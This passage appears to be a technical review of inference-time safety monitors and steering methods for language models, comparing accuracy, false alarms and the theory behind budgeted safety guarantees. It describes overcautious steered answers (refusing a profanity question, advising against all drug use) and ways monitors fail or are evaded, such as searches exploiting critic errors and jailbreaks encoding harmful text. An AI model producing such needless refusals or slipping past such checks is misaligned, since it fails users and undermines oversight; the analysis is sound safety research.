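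BRT-Align was a much more accurate monitor than SAP or RE-Control. On Llama-2-7B, SAP flagged every unsafe answer but also more than 99 per cent of the safe ones. RE-Control passed every safe answer and nearly every unsafe one. Both versions of BRT-Align caught nearly all the unsafe answers and passed at least three-quarters of the safe ones. RL-BRT-Align gave its first correct warning between tokens 7 and 12 on average, depending on the model.

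RE-Control was designed to read the last layer, but Karnik and Bansal gave it layer 20. This change doesn't seem to explain its failure, because when they tried both layers, layer 20 produced higher F1 scores on all five models, though even those were low. This is one of the few direct comparisons of layers on a forecasting task, and it supports the suspicion that the last layer is a poor place to look for harm.

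### BRT-Align as a steering method

Karnik and Bansal tested steering on the prompts that each base model had answered offensively, and measured how often the steered answer was inoffensive. The first four columns of figures show these percentages. The last two show the percentage of inoffensive answers over all prompts, with and without RL-BRT-Align.

| Base model | SAP | RE-Control | Sample-BRT-Align | RL-BRT-Align | All prompts, unsteered | All prompts, RL-BRT-Align |
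|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 | 33.4 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.0 | 48.4 | 70.6 | 73.1 | 90.1 | 95.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 | 38.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9 | 16.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 | 40.4 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

RL-BRT-Align did best on every model, but it clearly beat the simpler Sample-BRT-Align only on Falcon-7B and, by a smaller margin, on gpt-oss-20b. Across all prompts, the gains were modest (0.2 points on gpt-oss-20b) because most answers were already inoffensive.

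RE-Control did far better in Karnik and Bansal's test than in the test by Ji and colleagues, where it barely changed the safety rate. The different settings probably explain much of the gap. Ji and colleagues used 30 gradient steps of size 0.5 for each token. For Llama-2-7B, Karnik and Bansal used 200 steps of size 10, which would move the hidden state 133 times as far if the gradients were equally large. Even then, RE-Control's success rate on that model varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points, compared with 6 for RL-BRT-Align.

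Judging by the last two columns, RL-BRT-Align's edits also probably turned at least one in a hundred of Qwen2-1.5B's answers from inoffensive to offensive. Without steering, 8.0 per cent of the model's answers were offensive. Correcting 84.8 per cent of those and leaving the other answers alone would have left 1.2 per cent offensive. The measured figure was 3.2 per cent. The two results average over different training runs, and the success rate may vary between the three sets of prompts, but even the least favourable split between the sets would leave only 1.9 per cent. The same simple calculation gives a gap of one to two percentage points on the other models, though on three of them the split between prompt sets could explain most or all of it.

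### Do the steered answers still make sense?

Karnik and Bansal measured coherence as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the answer. On the prompts that had produced offensive answers, RL-BRT-Align scored lower than both SAP and RE-Control on all five models. The largest gap was on Ministral-8B, where it scored 0.416 and RE-Control scored 0.558. This measure can be misleading, because a good answer to an abusive prompt should move away from the prompt's subject, which lowers the score, while an answer that repeated the prompt would score very well.

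Their second measure, diversity, penalises repetition. It multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences:

$$D = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct sequences of } n \text{ words}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ words}}$$

If half the sequences of each of the three lengths were distinct, the diversity score would be 0.5³, or 0.125. On Qwen2-1.5B, RL-BRT-Align scored 0.355 and RE-Control scored 0.200, so RL-BRT-Align's edits seem to have made the text less repetitive. On Ministral-8B, RL-BRT-Align scored lower than RE-Control, at 0.422 compared with 0.501.

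Neither measure would detect a fluent answer that makes no sense. In one published example, Llama-2-7B had to continue the words "Regardless of your current feelings, how would". Without steering, it asked the reader to imagine being a victim of sexual violence. The steered answer instead asked the reader to imagine being a snowstorm, which is less disturbing, but a user is unlikely to consider it a good answer.

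The size of the edits may explain such results. Karnik and Bansal say their filter changes hidden states minimally, but for Qwen2-1.5B they allowed edits up to 100 in length, while the longest hidden state they measured at that layer had a length of 80. For Falcon-7B, the limit was 120 and the longest state was 117.5. An edit that long can completely replace the original state. If the software samples edits evenly from the permitted region, nearly all of them will be close to the maximum length, because almost all the volume of a region with so many dimensions lies near its surface. For Llama-2-7B, the limit was only 4 per cent of the longest state's length, although typical states may be much shorter.

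Karnik and Bansal chose these limits and the editing thresholds by adding up safety, coherence and diversity scores on the BeaverTails test set, which they also included in their final averages. They tuned RE-Control the same way, so the comparison between the methods is still reasonably fair, but the absolute figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### When the judge also trained the critic

Ji and colleagues used the same cost model and reward model to train the critic, to select answers during the search and to decide which final answers were safe. InferenceGuard's safety rate is therefore close to a measure of how often the search can find an answer that the cost model rates as safe. It is much weaker evidence of whether those ratings are right.

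Let $h$ be the share of a base model's answers that are truly harmful, $m$ the share of harmful answers that the cost model wrongly approves, and $a$ the share of harmless answers that it approves. If the search returns a random approved answer, the share of harmful answers among those it returns is

$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m + (1-h)\,a}$$

Suppose the cost model approves 10 per cent of harmful answers and 95 per cent of harmless ones. For a base model like Alpaca-7B, with $h$ around 0.7, the harmful share of approved answers is 0.07 / 0.355, or 20 per cent. The evaluation would report that all of these answers were safe when one in five was harmful. For a model like Beaver-7B, with $h$ around 0.24, the harmful share is only 3 per cent. The same flaw in the cost model therefore inflates the measured safety rate much more when the base model is unsafe, so the 91 per cent for Alpaca-7B is less trustworthy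 than the 100 per cent for Beaver-7B.

These figures are only an illustration, since the cost model's real error rates on these answers are unknown. They could also be too optimistic, because InferenceGuard picks the approved answer with the highest reward. A harmful answer that was wrongly approved may score well because it gives the user exactly what they asked for.

The rewards have the same weakness. On Beaver-7B, the average reward rose from 5.83 to 10.27, an increase of 4.4. The base model's rewards had a standard deviation of 1.62. If the scores for a single prompt were normally distributed with that spread, choosing the highest-scoring of 128 answers would raise the average by about 4.2, even if the scores reflected nothing users value. The actual search is more complicated, but a rise of that size on the reward model's own scale isn't evidence that people would prefer the answers.

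BRT-Align has a narrower judge. The classifier of offensive tweets provided its training labels and also decided which steered answers were safe. That classifier detects rudeness, which a dangerous answer need not contain. The UltraSafety prompts are harmful instructions, yet it marked 99.2 per cent of Falcon-7B's unsteered answers as safe. Falcon-7B is a pretrained model without safety training, so it is very unlikely to have refused nearly all of the prompts. It probably complied politely or rambled, and the classifier flags neither. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their tests don't cover harms such as misinformation or encouragement of self-harm. The method would work with a broader classifier.

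An independent judge would be a person or model that had no part in training or steering. It should rate the final steered answers, because a cost model's error rate on ordinary answers doesn't apply to answers that a search selected for low cost. The check can be small. If people rated 400 of Alpaca-7B's steered answers and found 90 per cent safe, the margin of error would be about three points either way. It also helps if a model used as the judge was trained on different data, because two models trained on the same human labels may both miss a harm that the labellers overlooked.

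Neither Ji and colleagues nor Karnik and Bansal report safety rates from such a judge, although both print sample answers that readers can assess. *Pref-CTRL* compared steered answers using judge models in addition to its reward model, but the judges did not rate safety alone. Its result is the best checked in this group but also among the smallest, with an advantage over RE-Control of only two percentage points on safety prompts.

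### False alarms on harmless answers

The rarer harmful answers are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. RL-BRT-Align catches 98.5 per cent of Llama-2-7B's offensive answers and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the others. On BeaverTails, about 141 of every 1,000 unsteered answers from this model are offensive. At those rates, the monitor would raise 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones, so 39 per cent of its alarms would be correct. On UltraSafety, where 4 per cent of answers are offensive, only 14 per cent would be correct. In a service where one answer in 1,000 is offensive, about one alarm in 250 would be correct.

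Karnik and Bansal tested detection on RealToxicity and UltraSafety with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it makes the F1 scores far higher than they would be in ordinary use.

A false alarm also triggers an edit. For Llama-2-7B, the filter starts editing at the monitor's threshold, so it would change about a quarter of inoffensive answers, which seems to conflict with the claim that it leaves them untouched. The damage seems limited, at least on the available measures. Coherence on this model fell only from 0.617 to 0.605 over all prompts.

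Some false alarms come from what the classifier counts as harmful. In another printed example, a user asks why one swear word is more appropriate than another. Without steering, gpt-oss-20b correctly explains that the first refers to a person and the second to excrement. With steering, it tells the user not to use profanity, and the classifier records this as an improvement.

InferenceGuard has a similar problem with a question about how to use drugs without becoming addicted. Its version without a critic answers that all drug use carries that risk and advises against using drugs at all. RE-Control advises following the recommended dose under medical supervision, which is more accurate and more useful for someone with a new prescription. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset, and Ji and colleagues did not test InferenceGuard on everyday prompts, so we can't tell from their results how often it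 would worsen an ordinary answer about medicines.

Other false alarms happen because a streaming guard has to score an answer before it is finished. For example, an answer might begin "Bleach and ammonia give off a poisonous gas when you mix them" and continue "so never use both on the same floor". A guard that scores only the text so far could stop the answer before the warning. A forecasting critic should handle this better if most of its training answers with similar openings ended in a warning.

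InferenceGuard's budget makes such cases harder, however, because a warning cannot offset the cost of an alarming sentence. If an answer about household chemicals contains three factual sentences about poisoning and the cost model scores each at 4, the total of 12 puts the answer over budget, even if its whole purpose is to prevent an accident. A perfect critic would correctly predict this, so retraining the critic on more answers wouldn't fix the mistake, which is in the scoring.

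Tan and colleagues built SEAT, which adds up risk over the whole answer and uses a reward to choose between branches of the answer. They compared it with eight earlier methods on four sets of attack prompts and two neutral datasets, and report that it resists attacks better and gives better ordinary answers. They were right to include neutral prompts, because a system that refuses everything would do perfectly on the attacks alone.

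Smoothing risk scores, for example by averaging them, can prevent false alarms but can also hide a harmful sentence. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, nine with a risk score of 0.1 and one with 0.9. A guard that stops at any score above 0.5 would block the answer, while one that applies the same threshold to the average, 0.18, would allow it. Allowing it is right if the high-scoring sentence is a warning about overdoses, but wrong if it is a working recipe for a poison. Smoothing can't distinguish these two answers because their scores are identical; only a more accurate score for that sentence could.

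Most steering methods come with no guarantee about how often they interfere with answers that would have been harmless anyway. A developer can at least estimate the rate by collecting 1,000 harmless answers, recording the highest risk score in each and setting the threshold so that only ten exceed it. About 1 per cent of harmless answers would then trigger an alarm, as long as they resemble the 1,000 collected. The developer would still have to measure how many harmful answers the critic misses at that threshold.

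### Unfamiliar prompts

BRT-Align's F1 scores remained high on RealToxicity and UltraSafety, two datasets it wasn't trained on. This shows that the critic can recognise offensive language after new kinds of prompt. But the same tweet classifier labelled both datasets and the training set, so the result doesn't show that the critic would recognise a new kind of harm.

The streaming score of Kelp, another detector, was 23 points lower on the WildGuard prompts when Wei and colleagues ran it than when its developers did, even though both used the same base model. Since results can differ that much on the same prompts, anyone building a service with different users, languages and subjects shouldn't rely on published accuracy figures.

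The tests of InferenceGuard and BRT-Align don't show how well a critic that reads hidden states would withstand people who deliberately try to evade it. Ji and colleagues leave that question to future work, as do Karnik and Bansal.

### Searching for the critic's mistakes

A search tends to favour candidates that the critic has overrated, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Write a candidate's score as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e$, and suppose that both follow normal distributions with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. If $M_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, choosing the best of $N$ candidates gives

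$$\text{apparent gain} = M_N\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{real gain} = M_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

For 128 candidates, $M_N$ is about 2.6. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the score rises by 3.7 while quality rises by 1.8. With 1,000 candidates, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In this example, the real gain keeps growing as candidates are added, but so does the amount by which the score overstates it.

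The outcome is worse if the critic makes very large errors on a few candidates. For example, it might score most answers accurately, but one in 500 might contain an odd phrase that it mistakes for a refusal. A user of the unsteered model would almost never see that phrase. A search through 128 candidates would include an answer containing it about 23 per cent of the time, and might choose that answer whenever it appeared. Testing the critic on ordinary answers would hardly reveal the flaw, because it affects only 0.2 per cent of them.

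InferenceGuard has some protection against its critic's errors because it scores each finished answer with a cost model before returning one. This check can reject an answer that the critic wrongly favoured if another candidate passes. But the critic was trained on the same cost model, so the check corrects only the critic's errors in predicting that model's scores. If the cost model itself misclassifies the odd phrase as a refusal, the final check will approve the answer too.

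A developer could reduce forecasting errors by training several critics and averaging their scores. If four critics make independent errors, averaging cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the real share of the apparent gain from 50 to 80 per cent. Running four would be practical because each adds little to the running time. However, their errors wouldn't be fully independent if they all learned from the same answers, and averaging can't remove mistakes that all four learned from the cost model.

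## Does a safety guarantee proved for the hidden states hold for the text?

A guarantee proved for the hidden states also holds for the text if the hidden states preserve everything that affects the harm scores, which is a reasonable assumption for InferenceGuard. Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy, the best possible rule for choosing each next token, would keep every answer within its safety budget. They also prove that this policy can work from hidden states alone. InferenceGuard only approximates such a policy, so it can still exceed the budget.

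### Limiting the average or limiting every answer

Suppose a model can give two answers to a request, and the safety budget is 10. The first answer has a harm cost of 2 and a helpfulness reward of 5, while the second has a harm cost of 18 and a reward of 9. If a policy gives the second answer with probability $p$, a limit on the average cost requires

$$2(1-p) + 18p \le 10$$

so $p$ can be at most 0.5. Because the second answer is more helpful, the best policy under this limit gives it as often as it can. Half the users then receive an answer that is far over budget. A limit on every answer requires $p = 0$.

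InferenceGuard takes its approach to this problem from *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), which studied simulated robots and similar control problems. *Sauté RL* points out that landing a plane safely with probability 0.99 may not be good enough. In one experiment, policies had to balance a double pendulum with a safety budget of 40. Two standard methods that limit the average cost satisfied their limit but favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. For a language model, prompts are the starting positions, so an average limit could allow harmful answers to some prompts if the answers to others were harmless enough.

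### Making overspending infinitely costly

Sauté is short for "safety augmented". The method adds the remaining budget $z$ to the information available to the policy, and it changes the task cost. In the version used by Ji and colleagues, the cost at each step becomes

$$\tilde C_\infty = \begin{cases} C_{\text{task}} & \text{if } z > 0 \\ +\infty & \text{if } z \le 0 \end{cases}$$

This turns a problem with a separate safety limit into an ordinary problem of minimising one cost. Because the method assumes safety costs are never negative, the software can enforce the limit step by step.

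The policy needs the balance as an input because the same situation can call for different levels of caution. A robot that has used 5 of its 40 units can take a shortcut that it should avoid after using 35. When Sootla and colleagues withheld the balance in the double-pendulum test, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse. McMahan and Zhu, in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also find that policies that must never exceed a budget need the accumulated cost. With text, the balance is convenient but not necessary, because the words so far already determine how much of the budget has been used.

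Sootla and colleagues could use their method with five existing learning algorithms because it changes the problem rather than the algorithm. This flexibility also matters for language models, because the Lagrangian approach generally needs gradients through the model, which Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### An optimal policy that reads hidden states

The first theorem replaces the infinite cost with a finite penalty $n$. Let $x$ stand for the key-value cache and the last hidden state after the text so far. The theorem's main equation is

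$$V_n(x, z) = \min_y \big[\, \tilde C_n(x, z, y) + \gamma\, V_n(x', z')\,\big]$$

where $y$ is a possible next token, and $x'$ and $z'$ are the hidden states and balance after adding it. $V_n$ is the lowest total cost that any policy can achieve from this point. This is a Bellman equation, the basis of most methods in reinforcement learning. An optimal policy picks the token that gives the minimum, and it needs only $x$ and $z$ to do so.

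The theorem also states that as $n$ grows, the values rise steadily towards those for an infinite penalty. Its last part connects the hidden states to the text. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ chooses tokens from hidden states, and that $\phi$ is the base model's computation of those states from the text. Ji and colleagues show that

$$V_{\text{text}}(\pi \circ \phi) = V_{\text{hidden}}(\pi)$$

A policy's total cost is the same whether it is measured on the text or on the hidden states, because each token has the same cost in both descriptions and leads to matching next states. A policy that minimises the total in one description therefore minimises it in the other.

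The proof shows only that the policy is optimal among policies that choose tokens from hidden states, a qualification the theorem's wording omits. A policy that read the text directly could do better if two texts with different harm scores had identical hidden states. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different texts almost never share even a last-token state, at least in exact arithmetic. Any rule for choosing tokens from the text can then be rewritten as a rule that uses hidden states, so the qualification rules out almost no policies.

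### Why a finite cost rules out overspending

The second theorem says that if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost when overspending costs infinity, it stays within budget with probability one. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $q$ be the probability that an answer overspends. If task costs are never negative and answers have at most $T$ tokens, the expected cost with a penalty of $n$ is at least

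$$q\, \gamma^T n$$

When $n$ is infinite, this is infinite even if $q$ is one in a million, so the expected cost can be finite only if $q = 0$. In the earlier example, the policy must therefore always choose the first answer.

With a finite penalty $n$, the same inequality limits the probability $q$ that a policy exceeds its cost budget. Suppose that $n$ is 1,000, answers have at most 128 tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.999, as in InferenceGuard. If a policy's expected cost is 12, then $q$ can be at most 12 / (0.88 × 1,000), or about 1.4 per cent.

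Ji and colleagues describe their guarantee as safety "with a probability approaching one". The theorem gives a probability of exactly one, but only for the optimal policy.

### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The central assumption is that hidden states reproduce the costs and transitions of the text. They reproduce the transitions because the base model, a transformer, computes the next hidden states from the cache and the next token. The costs come from a separate model that reads the text, so the hidden states must differ between any two texts that this model scores differently. The result from Nikolaou and colleagues also supports this.

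Editing hidden states would undermine the assumption that the text determines them. BRT-Align's edits affect the cache, so the same text can have different hidden states depending on which edits came earlier. InferenceGuard doesn't edit hidden states, so the text still determines them.

The theorems also require the costs and transitions to vary smoothly enough with the hidden states. This is easy to satisfy, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length can produce only finitely many texts. Their hidden states are therefore separate points, and any function defined only on such points is continuous.

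The assumption that safety costs are never negative is more troublesome. Ji and colleagues call it natural because violations usually incur a penalty. But with InferenceGuard and its critic, the average cost was −1.01 for Alpaca-7B and −2.94 for Beaver-7B. In the 2025 preprint, they don't explain how these figures fit the assumption or mention counting negative scores as zero.

If the software does use negative scores, an answer could have one block with a cost of 12 followed by another with a cost of −4. Ignoring the discount, its balance would go from 10 to −2 and then to 2. The theorem's optimal policy would still avoid this answer, because the infinite cost applies as soon as the balance reaches zero. The safety guarantee would therefore still hold, although the policy might reject some helpful answers whose total cost is within the limit. InferenceGuard could accept the answer, however,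 because its critic learns from the final balance and its rule for finished answers checks only that balance.

The first theorem also assumes that task costs are never negative, but in the experiments an average reward of 10.27 means an average task cost of −10.27. This is easier to fix. For example, if no reward exceeds 20, adding 20 to every task cost makes them all non-negative.

Finally, the second theorem needs at least one policy with a finite cost. This is a modest requirement for text, because the policy can choose any sequence of tokens. A short refusal should be within budget for almost any prompt, unless the cost model penalises refusals.

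### From the optimal policy to 128 candidates

No system can check every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Llama-3.1-8B, there are more than $10^{650}$ possible answers of 128 tokens. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for budgets that a policy must never exceed, but these algorithms work only when the costs have limited precision and there are few enough states to list in a table, and text has far too many states for that.

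InferenceGuard samples candidates from the base model instead. If a fraction $s$ of the base model's answers to a prompt are safe, the probability that $N$ independent answers are all unsafe is

$$(1-s)^N$$

If each answer independently has probability $s$ of being safe, the chance that all 128 answers are unsafe is about $10^{-79}$ when $s$ is 0.76, but 88 per cent when $s$ is 0.001. With $s$ at 0.001, reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 4,600 answers. InferenceGuard's block-by-block search and retries should do better than this simple calculation suggests. But Ji and colleagues acknowledge that even if a rule would eventually find a safe answer, they can't work out from that how many samples they need.

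If the retries also fail, the software continues with unsafe candidates. The base model samples from its full vocabulary, so the chance of this is never zero, though it may be small on most prompts. InferenceGuard is therefore not almost surely safe in the strict sense. Its 91.04 per cent safety rate on Alpaca-7B shows that the shortfall can matter in practice.

The trained critic also differs from the theorem's value function $V_n$, because it learns what usually happens when the base model writes the rest of the answer, while $V_n$ assumes the best possible choice of every later token. With an infinite penalty, the base model's average cost would be infinite for almost every unfinished answer, because the model always has some chance of writing something harmful. Estimating safety and task cost separately avoids this problem, but the theorem doesn't justify accepting a prefix when its estimated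 chance of staying within budget is just over 0.5.

The finite penalty is less of a concern than it may seem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) shows that a large enough finite penalty makes an optimal policy always choose safe actions, although computing the values it needs requires knowing how each action changes the state. With text, this is known, because choosing a token simply adds it to the answer. If task costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, every safe answer costs at most $c_{\max}$ and every overspending answer costs at least $\gamma^T n$. An optimal policy will therefore always choose a safe answer, if one exists, when

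$$n > \frac{c_{\max}}{\gamma^T}$$

With a maximum task cost of 20 and InferenceGuard's settings, a penalty of 23 is enough.

A very large penalty can make training harder. In the double-pendulum test by Sootla and colleagues, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but some of these runs reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. They attribute this to numerical problems, because the penalty was so much larger than the ordinary task costs, which were between 0 and 1. InferenceGuard's critic avoids these problems because it doesn't have to learn the penalty.

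Their other experiments also show that a trained policy can fall short of the theorem's guarantee. On the pendulum swing-up task, every test run of their method stayed within budget, and they describe the policies as safe with probability one. But they tested 100 runs for each of five trained policies, and 500 runs without a violation can't rule out a true violation rate of up to 0.6 per cent. In a harder simulation, where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas, a few runs exceeded the budget.

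### Safe according to which model?

Neither proof requires the cost model to be accurate. If a faulty cost model gave every text a cost of zero, both theorems would still hold, and every answer would count as safe with probability one. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the cost model detects harm.

The preprint's abstract contains a guarantee of safe responses "almost surely" but doesn't mention this condition. In a later abstract, Ji and colleagues limit the guarantee to the given cost model and to sufficiently large penalties. This claim is much more accurate, but a reader who sees only the title could still miss the limitation.

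Ji and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantees hold for jailbreaks. Formally they do, because the theorems don't restrict the prompt. But a jailbreak could make the base model write dangerous instructions in a code that the cost model doesn't recognise, so the answer would be harmful but still within budget.

### What the theorems add

A developer doesn't need either theorem to guarantee that every answer passes the cost model. The software only needs to check each finished answer and replace any that exceeds the budget with a refusal that the cost model has already approved for that prompt. With Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard would have to do this for about 9 per cent of the test prompts. Users would lose whatever was helpful in those answers, but the measured safety rate would be 100 per cent.

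The theorems are more useful as a guide to finding answers that are both safe and helpful. They show that a value function that takes the remaining budget as an input is enough, in principle, to find the most helpful answer within the limit, without the developer having to tune a weight that trades harm against helpfulness. In Ji and colleagues' tests, methods that tracked the budget did better than those with a Lagrangian penalty, as the theory suggests.

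Experiments by Sootla and colleagues also support training with varied starting budgets. They trained policies with random budgets between 5 and 100, then tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. These policies kept to the limits more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

However, getting closer to the theorem's optimum wouldn't always improve the answers, because its objective doesn't require the text to resemble what the base model would normally write. A perfect search would return the sequence of tokens with the highest reward within the budget, even if it was nonsense that exploited a flaw in the reward model. By sampling from the base model, InferenceGuard gives up the theorem's guarantee but makes such answers less likely.
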